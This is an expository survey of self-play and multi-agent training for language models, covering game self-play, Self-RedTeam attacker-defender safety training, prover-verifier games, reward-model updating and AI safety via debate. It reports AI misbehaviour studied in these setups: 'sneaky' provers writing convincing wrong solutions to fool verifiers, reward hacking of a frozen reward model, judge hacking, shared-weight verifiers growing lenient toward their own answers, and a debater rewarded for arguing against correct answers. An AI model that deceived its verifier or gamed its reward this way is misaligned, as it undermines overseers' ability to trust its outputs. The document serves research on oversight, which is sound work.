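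The models did get better at games. On larger versions of the three games, such as tic-tac-toe on a 5×5 board, Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate rose from 11.0% to 36.1%, compared with 18.4% after imitation. Its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash across six games, three of them new to the model, rose from 18.7% to 59.5%. But the instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without any game training.

The model probably made some of its early progress by learning to make valid moves. Before training, tic-tac-toe games lasted 1.7 moves on average. Winning takes at least five, so many games must have ended because a player made an invalid move.

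### Self-play and fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues argue that self-play works because the opponent improves along with the learner. They compared it with training against a fixed model, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite:

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

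They take the rise to 62.5% as a sign that the model was exploiting a static opponent. But ordinary learning would also raise the win rate, and the self-play model improved against a related Gemini model too, from 12.5% to 67.4%. The steady 50% in the last column is also uninformative, because two versions only 16 steps apart will be about equal whether the model is improving, standing still or cycling through strategies as in matching pennies.

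The reasoning benchmarks are better evidence. The untrained model averaged 34.0%. After training on Kuhn Poker alone, the self-play model averaged 43.4%, while the model trained against Gemini averaged 33.4% and one trained against a Mistral model averaged 29.6%. Training against random moves made the model collapse. These results also count against the idea that the benchmark gains come only from learning to format answers correctly, since a model trained against a fixed opponent learns the same format.

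It is less clear that self-play helped because the opponent kept changing. A learner that loses every game, as this one did against Gemini at step 16, receives the same reward whatever it does. The baseline soon falls to −1, the advantages shrink to zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Self-play provides evenly matched games from the start, and wins and losses are most informative in such games. A fixed opponent of about the learner's own strength would separate the effect of a changing opponent from that of an even match, but the experiments did not include one.

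Self-play can also stop providing a useful training signal if too many games end in draws. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, for example. When Li and colleagues reran the SPIRAL games on four models for their GameSmith work, the share of draws rose from 7–13% to 25–31% within 200 steps.

### The collapse of reasoning without role baselines

Without RAE, the models stopped reasoning. Their messages shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than the move itself, and mathematics accuracy fell from 35% to 12%. With RAE, messages stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and scores kept rising.

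*SPIRAL* gives inconsistent timings for this collapse, within 100 steps in one place and after 200 in another. In its description of the training curves, mathematics performance crashes at around step 150, just as the reasoning disappears, and the gradients fall to almost zero after step 200. The collapse therefore probably happened between steps 100 and 200.

A habit learned in games can make a model worse at mathematics, because it uses the same weights for both. Li and colleagues produced a similar effect on purpose by training models to imitate game moves with the reasoning deleted. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 benchmarks fell from 45.5% to 28.8%. Larger models often answered benchmark questions in the form of a game move.

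It is less clear why role baselines prevent the collapse. Liu and colleagues credit the reduction in noise, but judging by the average win rates, this reduction was probably small. If the first player wins with probability p and there are no draws, a perfect role baseline lowers the average squared advantage by a fraction (2p − 1)². The first player's win rate in self-play rose from 42.7% to 62.4% during training, so the reduction would be 2% at the start and 6% at the end. Noise in the running average used as the baseline adds back about 2.6% with a decay of 0.95. The average win rates may hide larger imbalances in individual games, and a game with an 80% win rate would have a reduction of 36%. But noise reduction is not a convincing explanation unless one of the three games was that lopsided.

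*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also keeps separate statistics for each role during self-play on competitive games and a small version of Hanabi.

RAE has trouble when there are many games. Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 new games and expanded the collection into 336 variants. A training run may play a variant only a few times, and a running average that starts at zero with a decay of 0.95 covers only 23% of the distance to the true value after five plays. In their tests, RAE lowered scores here for much of the run.

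Their replacement, CRAB, plays each sampled variant five times per step. The baseline for each game is the average of two numbers, the same player's mean result in the other four games and a prediction based on the variant's rules, its size and who moves first. If the other four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is. It beat RAE by 0.5 to 2.2 points on four models.

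### Does the skill transfer to mathematics?

To explain the higher scores, Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning habits common to games and mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to classify 290 games of Kuhn Poker and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Among those from late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, expected-value calculations in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, and pattern recognition in 35% and 45%. They describe the result for case-by-case analysis as near-perfect transfer.

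Similar percentages show only that a habit is common in both domains. Splitting a problem into cases is standard in mathematics, and a model can learn it without ever playing poker. A test of transfer would compare how much these habits change in the model trained on games with how much they change in a model trained without them. The prompts given to GPT-4.1 were also leading. One included the claim that patterns found in both domains "show transfer" and a request to explain why they transfer well.

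In the paper's example of expected-value reasoning in mathematics, the model does use that reasoning but gets the wrong answer. The problem is to find the average of A + BC + DEF over all the ways of assigning six numbers to the letters. The model calculates the average of BC by multiplying the average of B by the average of C. That works for independent quantities, but B and C aren't independent, because the number assigned to B can't also be assigned to C.

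The benchmark scores are stronger evidence, and three other groups have since tested SPIRAL's method:

| Test | Model | Benchmarks | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.0 | 44.5 | +10.5 |
| STRATAGEM | Qwen3-4B-Base | the same 8 | 33.1 | 37.5 | +4.4 |
| MARSHAL | Qwen3-4B | 7 | 60.7 | 63.8 | +3.0 |
| GameSmith | Qwen3-4B-Base, after imitation | 13 | 60.6 | 62.5 | +1.9 |

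*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest replication, which used the official code. Half of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva Math, while accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 50% to 45%. The training runs took about 30 GPU-hours, versus about 200 for the original, so less training may explain part of the shortfall.

In the MARSHAL test, the whole gain came from two benchmarks. On AMC 2023, the trained model solved four more problems than the untrained one. On AQUA, which consists of multiple-choice algebra problems, training raised the score from 39.8% to 51.2%, but the untrained model scored 80.7% in a debate format. Its low starting score therefore probably came more from errors in answer format than from trouble with algebra.

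GameSmith's result is the gain from self-play after a model has imitated a stronger player. On three other models, that gain was 0.2 to 1.1 points. Li and colleagues also checked whether games are an especially good source of reasoning to imitate. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the three SPIRAL games and a same-sized set of ordinary reasoning problems worked about equally well (60.6% and 60.8%). The games did about a point better on two other models and 11 points worse on a fourth.

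So the transfer seems real, but it was a few points rather than ten in independent tests, and models that already reason well gain little from it.

Feng and colleagues blame the reward for the limited transfer. A win is worth the same whether the player reasoned "a king beats a queen" or listed the possible cases and computed expected values, and only the second approach is any use in mathematics. STRATAGEM therefore adjusts the advantage:

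new advantage = game advantage · φ + 0.2 · ψ.

GPT-4 supplies both scores. φ runs from 0 to 1 and rates how general the reasoning is, while ψ runs from −1 to 1 and rates whether it deepens from turn to turn. Multiplying the advantage by φ preserves it in full for a win through general reasoning with φ = 1 and removes it for a win through card-specific knowledge with φ = 0. The same multiplier applies to losses, so φ favours general reasoning only if general reasoning tends to win. The second term directly rewards high scores from the judge, which makes judge hacking possible.

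STRATAGEM averages 43.3% over the same eight benchmarks. This is well above the 37.5% that Feng and colleagues got when they reran SPIRAL, but below the 44.5% that SPIRAL originally reported.

### Attack and defence

In safety training, developers often look for weaknesses in a fixed model, train the model to resist them and start again. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns this cycle into a continuous game called Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a starting request, which may be harmful or harmless, and the defender replies. A frozen classifier then judges whether the request and the reply were each harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

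The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harm and another for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth 1, the totals are:

| Request | Reply | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

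The attacker receives the opposite amounts. When half the requests are harmful and half are harmless, a defender that refuses everything averages 1, while one that can tell the two kinds apart averages 2. The attacker also earns a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless, and both roles earn a bonus for correct formatting, so the full game isn't exactly zero-sum.

The update uses a PPO-style clipped objective and normalises advantages separately for each role. Liu and colleagues found the separate normalisation critical. By the arithmetic above, if a defender wins 90% of simple win-or-lose games, a role baseline cuts the average squared advantage by 64%, which may be why separate normalisation matters more here than in tic-tac-toe.

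They also prove that at equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium score cannot be negative. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee covers only unsafe replies that the reward model detects, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

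In practice the defences improved, but many attacks still succeeded. For a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, the success rate of one difficult set of attacks fell from 74% to 51% after training only the defender on fixed attacks, and to 27% with self-play. Both methods made the model worse at ordinary conversation, lowering its win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 37% to 21–23%. Adding supervised examples of ordinary replies to self-play training brought the win rate back to 38%, but raised the attack success rate from 27% to 37%. The success rate of an automated attacker that adapts over several turns fell only from 76% to 66%.

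Self-play also kept the attacker's tactics varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attempts, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. To check for judge hacking, Liu and colleagues tested the models with classifiers not used in training, and the safety gains remained.

### Bargaining, where both sides can gain

SPIRAL's negotiation game scores trade as a contest with one winner. Real trade is a mixed game, since both sides can benefit. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who will pay at most b and a seller who will accept at least s, where neither knows the other's limit. At a price p, the buyer gains b − p and the seller gains p − s. If b is 100 and s is 60, a trade at any price between them creates a total gain of 40. If b is below s, they should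 not trade.

Bergemann and colleagues chose not to use self-play for the reinforcement learning. They worried that two models adapting to each other might settle into a degenerate way of playing. Their Qwen3 models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had held with itself, then trained with GRPO against a fixed GPT-4.1, playing buyer or seller at random. The reward is

R = 0.5 · valid format + 0.5 · working commands + 0.5 · consistency + share of the gain.

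Consistency means, for example, not accepting an offer worse than one the model has already turned down. The last term is 0 if there is no deal.

Imitation and reinforcement learning had opposite effects. Against GPT-4.1, the eight-billion-parameter buyer's share of the gain in completed deals rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, but it closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the number of deals but cut the share to 20.4%. When no profitable deal existed, the smaller model as seller wrongly made a deal in 4.0% of negotiations before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, an opponent it had not trained with, the final rate was 6.5%.

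Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward, which assigns a share of 0 both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal at a loss. That explains why the model did not learn to refuse bad deals, but it does not fully explain the smaller share, because a larger share still earns a higher reward. If the model halves its share, it must close at least twice as many deals to keep its total reward from falling.

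A negotiator can close more deals without accepting worse ones. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five untrained models, o3 had the highest share of the gain and closed deals at the highest rate. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price and then made large concessions. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, had the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

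## Training provers and their verifier in alternation

There is no rule for deciding whether a written solution is easy to check, as there is for deciding who has won a game. A prover-verifier game instead uses a learned verifier to score the solutions, and the verifier keeps training as the model that writes them improves. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used such a game to train a model on school-level math word problems.

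*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of its work, describes an attempt to fix a side effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. A model rewarded only for correct final answers solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones.

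### Two roles and a verifier

One large model, the prover, plays two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, its prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and the wrong solution should still convince the verifier. The verifier is a separate model, pretrained with about a thousandth as much compute as the prover. It reads a problem x and a solution z and gives a score V(x, z).

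The verifier learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, by minimising

average of −log σ( V(correct) − V(wrong) ) + λ · average of V²,

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If the correct solution scores one point higher than the wrong one, the first term is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the term is 1.31. The second term keeps scores near zero. The published formula lacks the minus sign, which must be a misprint, since without it the verifier would learn to prefer wrong solutions.

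The prover's reward depends on the relative score V′, which is a solution's score minus the average for the same problem and role. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role and −V′ when it does not. For four solutions, this gives:

| Solution | V′ | Reward, helpful role | Reward, sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
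| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a wrong but fairly convincing solution is penalised less than a correct but unconvincing one, which Kirchner and colleagues intended. They also tried a reward that puts correctness first. It equals the verifier's score if the solution's correctness matches the role, and −2 otherwise. With that reward, the two roles developed different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then get most labels right by recognising the style, without checking any mathematics. With the reward in the table, the roles were easy to tell apart in early rounds but almost indistinguishable by the last.

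### One round of training

The training problems have known answers and fall into two halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier. A round goes as follows:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights. It trains on solutions by the untrained prover and by the provers from all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each.
2. The verifier is now frozen, and the prover also starts from its original weights. For each problem, chance decides the role, and the prover writes a batch of solutions.
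3. A program checks the final answers, the verifier scores the solutions, and PPO updates the prover, with a small penalty for drifting from its starting point.
4. The prover phase ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones. Solutions by the new prover then join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Only the data carry over from one round to the next. The verifier is also trained on solutions from older provers, so the sneaky role cannot simply return to a trick that worked two rounds earlier. Training the verifier only on the latest prover's solutions could make both sides cycle through the same strategies, as in matching pennies.

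OpenAI gives an example of how the tricks change. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky solution correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then claims that five times nine is 36. In round 3, the sneaky solution gets the arithmetic right but misreads the problem, multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. This kind of mistake is harder to notice.

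### What changed over the rounds

The verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues tested it by training new provers that played only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, after the initial round none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4. The verifier also became better at picking a correct solution from a batch that was half correct and half wrong.

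A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and led to rambling, repetitive solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to it. Untuned settings could also explain both failures.

In later rounds, the helpful role solved more problems and people found its solutions easier to judge. In the main human study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements. By the last round, they judged the helpful solutions as accurately as those of the untrained prover, even though the trained prover solved many more problems. Part of the gain in problems solved could come from longer training, because both roles train until the sneaky role succeeds, which took more steps in later rounds. However, runs of fixed length showed broadly similar behaviour.

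The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy fell from round to round despite practice, but fatigue could have contributed to the decline. The pilot also included a game without roles, where the prover was rewarded only for a high verifier score. That game made verifiers more robust to some attacks, but human accuracy did not change significantly.

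### Why the verifier moves first

The idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In one of the paper's tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover always argues that it does. In training, the two learned a good protocol in which the prover sends coordinates and the verifier looks there. If the image has no blue plus, no coordinates will help the prover.

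Whether the game favours such a protocol depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover must commit first, half the images contain a plus, and the verifier cannot find one unaided. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes". If the prover sends useful coordinates, the verifier can learn to answer "yes" with probability 0.99 when there is a plus and 0.01 when there is not. The prover's average loss is then (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. The prover does best by sending the same message for every image, which tells the verifier nothing. The verifier can then do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5, and the prover's loss is only 0.69.

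If the verifier commits first, it can adopt the rule "say yes only if there is a plus at the coordinates". The prover's best response is then to send the coordinates of a plus whenever there is one. If both choose at once, this protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, since neither can gain by changing alone. The verifier must also commit before it sees the problem. Otherwise it could always give that problem's answer, and the messages would be irrelevant.

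Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, the equilibria are exactly the reliable protocols. These are Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player chooses while anticipating the other's best response. The proof assumes that at least one available verifier is reliable. If the current protocol is unreliable, the verifier can do better by switching to a reliable one, because the prover will adapt. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the result to several provers.

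Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the helpful and sneaky roles, but their training only approximates a verifier that moves first. The long prover phase against a frozen verifier approximates a best response, but the verifier learns from the tricks of past provers and does not anticipate those of the next one. The theorem also puts no limit on the verifier's computation, so it shows that the incentives are right without showing that a small verifier can judge solutions reliably.

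### The cost of checkable answers

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness, and according to OpenAI it improved about half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

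One cause may be that the same text has to serve both the model and its reader. A model solves problems better when it can try things out and correct itself in writing, but a reader wants a short, direct argument. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and a second turn the result into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee built this version by first training a solver only for correctness and then freezing it. A translator then rewrites each solution, again in two roles. The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong, and make it convincing. The sneaky translator must argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and it is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. The verifier still learns to tell correct from wrong.

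Their theorem says that a faithful translator, a sneaky translator and a verifier that moves first are in equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer;
- the verifier accepts all of that translator's correct solutions;
- the verifier rejects every wrong solution anyone could write.

A perfect verifier would have zero loss, so the verifier's loss at equilibrium must also be zero. If the verifier accepted some wrong solution, the sneaky translator would switch to that solution and the loss would rise. If the faithful translator changed the solver's answer, it could get more reward by keeping it. None of this requires the solver to be right, so the theorem separates checkability from correctness.

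When the solver is wrong, the reward used in practice differs from the one in the theorem. A faithful translation that scores above its group's average receives minus its standardised score, and one at or below the average receives −2. Each group has four translations, so no standardised score can exceed 1.73, and an above-average translation always receives more than −2. The highest reward goes to a translation just above average. This discourages highly convincing arguments for wrong answers without ever favouring plainly unconvincing ones.

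The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7B and the verifier from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was:

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which is close to what it was rewarded for, so the second and third rows were almost bound to match. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check, but Kim and Lee ran no human study and offer only sample outputs, which became shorter and more structured. Their version of the ordinary game also lost 35 points, compared with 20 in the original, and they acknowledge that its prover could not reason before writing the proof. Letting it do so might remove much of that loss without a translator.

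A translation also reveals little about how the solver reached its answer, though it helps readers judge whether the answer is right.

### What updating the reward model prevents

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen reward model with one that keeps learning. Their reward model is a verifier that takes the problem, a reference answer and the model's solution as input. In each training step, GRPO first updates the policy on 16 solutions per problem, scored by the reward model. The reward model then learns to score a correct solution above a wrong one, with the same kind of pairwise loss as in the prover-verifier game.

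Each pair has one correct and one wrong solution. For the correct one, Cooper picks a solution from the policy that a rule-based checker accepts. For the wrong one, a language model rewrites the correct solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms the change. Cooper doesn't use rejected solutions as wrong examples because the checker is strict about format and rejects many correct ones. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct (96%), but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct ones. About 28% of the rejected solutions were therefore correct and would have been labeled as wrong when training the reward model.

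The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.93 | 38.50 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91 | 24.80 |
| Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

With the frozen reward model, the training reward rose almost to its maximum of 1 while test accuracy collapsed, a clear case of reward hacking. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Training with the frozen model probably hurt Qwen even more than the published average of 38.91% suggests, because the five scores listed for that setup average 29.2%.

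A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well it withstands training. The frozen model classified 89.4% of test solutions correctly and still failed during training. Cooper's reward model stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so the updates made it safer to train against without making it noticeably more accurate. Unlike the prover-verifier game, Cooper never trains its reward model on the policy outputs that fooled it. Its updates may still work because the correct solution and its rewritten copy share the policy's current style and differ mainly in the answer, which teaches the reward model to ignore style.

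Cooper's advantage over the rule-based checker is only about half a point on each model, and Cooper depends on that checker for its labels. The experiment shows that a learned reward can be kept from collapsing when a reliable check is available, but not that joint updating would be enough without one.

### When the labels also come from models

Many tasks have no answer key, and a correct final result does not show that a written proof is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a proof verifier and a proof generator in alternation. Human experts first scored proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

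A verifier can earn that reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while citing flaws that do not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the verifier's reports, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores, although these ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in the reward.

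As the generator improved, people found its errors harder to spot, and models took over the labelling. The verifier examines each new proof many times and writes a report each time. If enough reports give the same lowest score and the meta-verifier confirms their objections, the proof receives that score. If no report contains a confirmed flaw, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two iterations this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts.

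The process guards better against false alarms than against missed flaws. If each reading has a 20% chance of catching a flaw and the readings are independent, 16 readings all miss it less than 3% of the time. But if the verifier cannot recognise a certain kind of flaw, more readings do not help. The process then labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to miss the same kind of flaw. Any such gaps did not prevent strong results, since the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as marked by experts. Shao and colleagues did not report a run with a frozen verifier, so how much the alternation contributed is unknown.

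*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels. One model both solves problems and verifies solutions. As in TTRL, training treats the model's most common answer to a problem as correct. The verifier role earns a reward for accepting solutions with that answer and for rejecting an equal number with the rarest answer. Without solutions to reject, it could earn full reward by accepting everything. Training skips a problem if the verifier does not accept most of the solutions it checks that give the most common answer.

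On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%, while under TTRL it stayed at about 70%. Some of that rise comes from skipping problems, but benchmark accuracy also improved. A seven-billion-parameter model averaged 43.8% on its first attempt, against 41.1% with TTRL, and 45.8% after correcting itself. The verifier can learn to catch common mistakes because the majority answer is usually right, so across many problems sound reasoning tends to go with the label "correct". If the majority answer were usually wrong, the same procedure would train the verifier to approve errors. The filter also keeps the verifier from learning from its false alarms, since training skips any problem where it wrongly rejects the majority answer.

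Freezing the verifier is also risky. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), which also trains without known answers, a frozen verifier made more and more errors as the generator changed, and results were worse on all five benchmarks.

Correct labels are also not always enough when the prover and verifier share weights. *V1* (2026) scores programs with real tests, but joint training could still collapse. If the model earned verifier rewards for recognising that both programs in a pair were wrong, it could learn to write empty programs, which are easy to recognise as wrong. Training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program removed that incentive. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) keeps labelled examples in the verifier's training data but finds that they do not fully stop a shared model from becoming too lenient towards its own answers. It therefore adds a penalty for approving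 failed answers. Kirchner and colleagues' game avoids this kind of collusion by giving the verifier its own weights, so training the verifier does not change the prover.

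## Debate before a fixed judge: the Google DeepMind experiment

A model in training tends to find the flaws in any frozen reward model. Prover-verifier training addresses this by updating the verifier. Debate training instead keeps the judge frozen and adds an opponent, which is rewarded for persuading the judge that the model's answer is wrong.

### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn it by self-play. Once trained, a model can answer without a debate, because training has favoured answers that win debates.

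The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, suppose the judge can only check whether a single number is prime, and Alice falsely claims that there are 26 primes up to 100 (there are 25). She must also say how many are in each half of the range. Her total is wrong, so at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice must then divide that half the same way. After at most seven halvings they reach a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice must call prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. A range of a billion numbers would take only 30 halvings.

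Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect players, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A judge who only checks a finished solution is limited to NP. The theorem assumes that the judge never errs on the last small step, and Irving and colleagues worried that people might not give up false beliefs they already hold.

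Their only experiment used handwritten digits and a search algorithm in place of trained debaters. The judge, an image classifier, was right 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels of a digit. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. Moving second helped it slightly, with a win rate of 90.4% compared with 87.4% when it moved first.

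### Language models that learn to debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. One copy defended the right answer and another a tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

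They used a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the better one. At each of its turns, the debater wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. A speech's reward was the judge's average final confidence in the debater's side. Ordinary DPO would record only which speech did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, setting the target preference to

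σ(7 · (reward of speech 1 − reward of speech 2)), where σ is the same function as in the prover-verifier loss.

If the rewards are 0.7 and 0.5, the model learns to prefer the first speech with a probability of 80%.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a single "consultant" to argue for an assigned answer with no opponent did not help. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves.

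Refutation seems to have contributed little to the gain, most of which came from reading both sides. Over the course of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% when it read speeches by two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% after a debate. Debates with one speech per side, where nobody can reply, did as well as longer ones. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model choose better answers.

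### Alice, Bob and eight votes

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment that tests this. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on rewards from a model acting as judge. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice and Bob share the weights of one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

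The judge votes eight times on each debate. If r is the share of votes for Alice, then

Alice's reward = r, Bob's reward = 1 − r.

With six votes for Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The two rewards always add to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting one half from each would make it zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. Repeated votes also give a finer signal than a single verdict, since a critique that wins two more votes raises Bob's reward by 0.25 even if Alice keeps her majority.

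Bob's prompt conflicts with his reward. The prompt calls him an honest broker and tells him to confirm correct solutions, but he loses reward whenever the judge believes Alice, even when she is right. Early in training he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did. A second prompt, which told him to make the strongest case against Alice, led to the same behaviour.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, because they would deploy only Alice's first answer. Bob's role is to challenge that answer as hard as he can. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt.

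Both players reasoned before they wrote, and neither the opponent nor the judge saw this reasoning. Bob's visible critique had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

### Fixing the start and varying one turn

To collect several critiques of the same solution, as methods such as GRPO require, the DeepMind team used a sampling method they call "prefix-then-diverge":

1. For each problem, the software picks one turn at random, with every turn equally likely.
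2. The model writes a single message for each earlier turn. These messages are now fixed.
3. At the chosen turn, the model writes several alternative messages.
4. Each alternative continues to the end of the debate, with one message for each remaining turn, and the judge votes.
5. The update uses only the messages from the chosen turn.

Suppose the software picks Bob's turn and four critiques of the same solution leave Alice with 7, 6, 5 and 2 votes. Bob's rewards are 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.375. If the mean is the baseline, the last critique has an advantage of +0.375 and the first has −0.25. Alice's solution is the same in all four debates, so its quality does not affect the comparison.

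AT-GRPO also compares messages written in reply to the same prompt, but it passes only the best candidate on to the next agent. In the DeepMind experiment, the earlier messages are ordinary samples, so each role practises on the kind of debate it would face in use. However, much of the training goes to turns that nobody will deploy. In a three-turn debate, only one problem in three trains Alice's first answer. That answer's reward also depends on the single critique that follows it, which adds noise.

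### How to tell whether the judge still works

The judge's plain accuracy is a misleading measure in this setting. If Alice solves 70% of the problems, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time. The team therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and −1 for verdicts that are always wrong:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ].

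TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts.

Take 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and compare a careful judge with a gullible one:

| Judge | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 | 7 | 15 | 15 | 78% | 0.44 |
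| Gullible | 69 | 1 | 2 | 28 | 71% | 0.14 |

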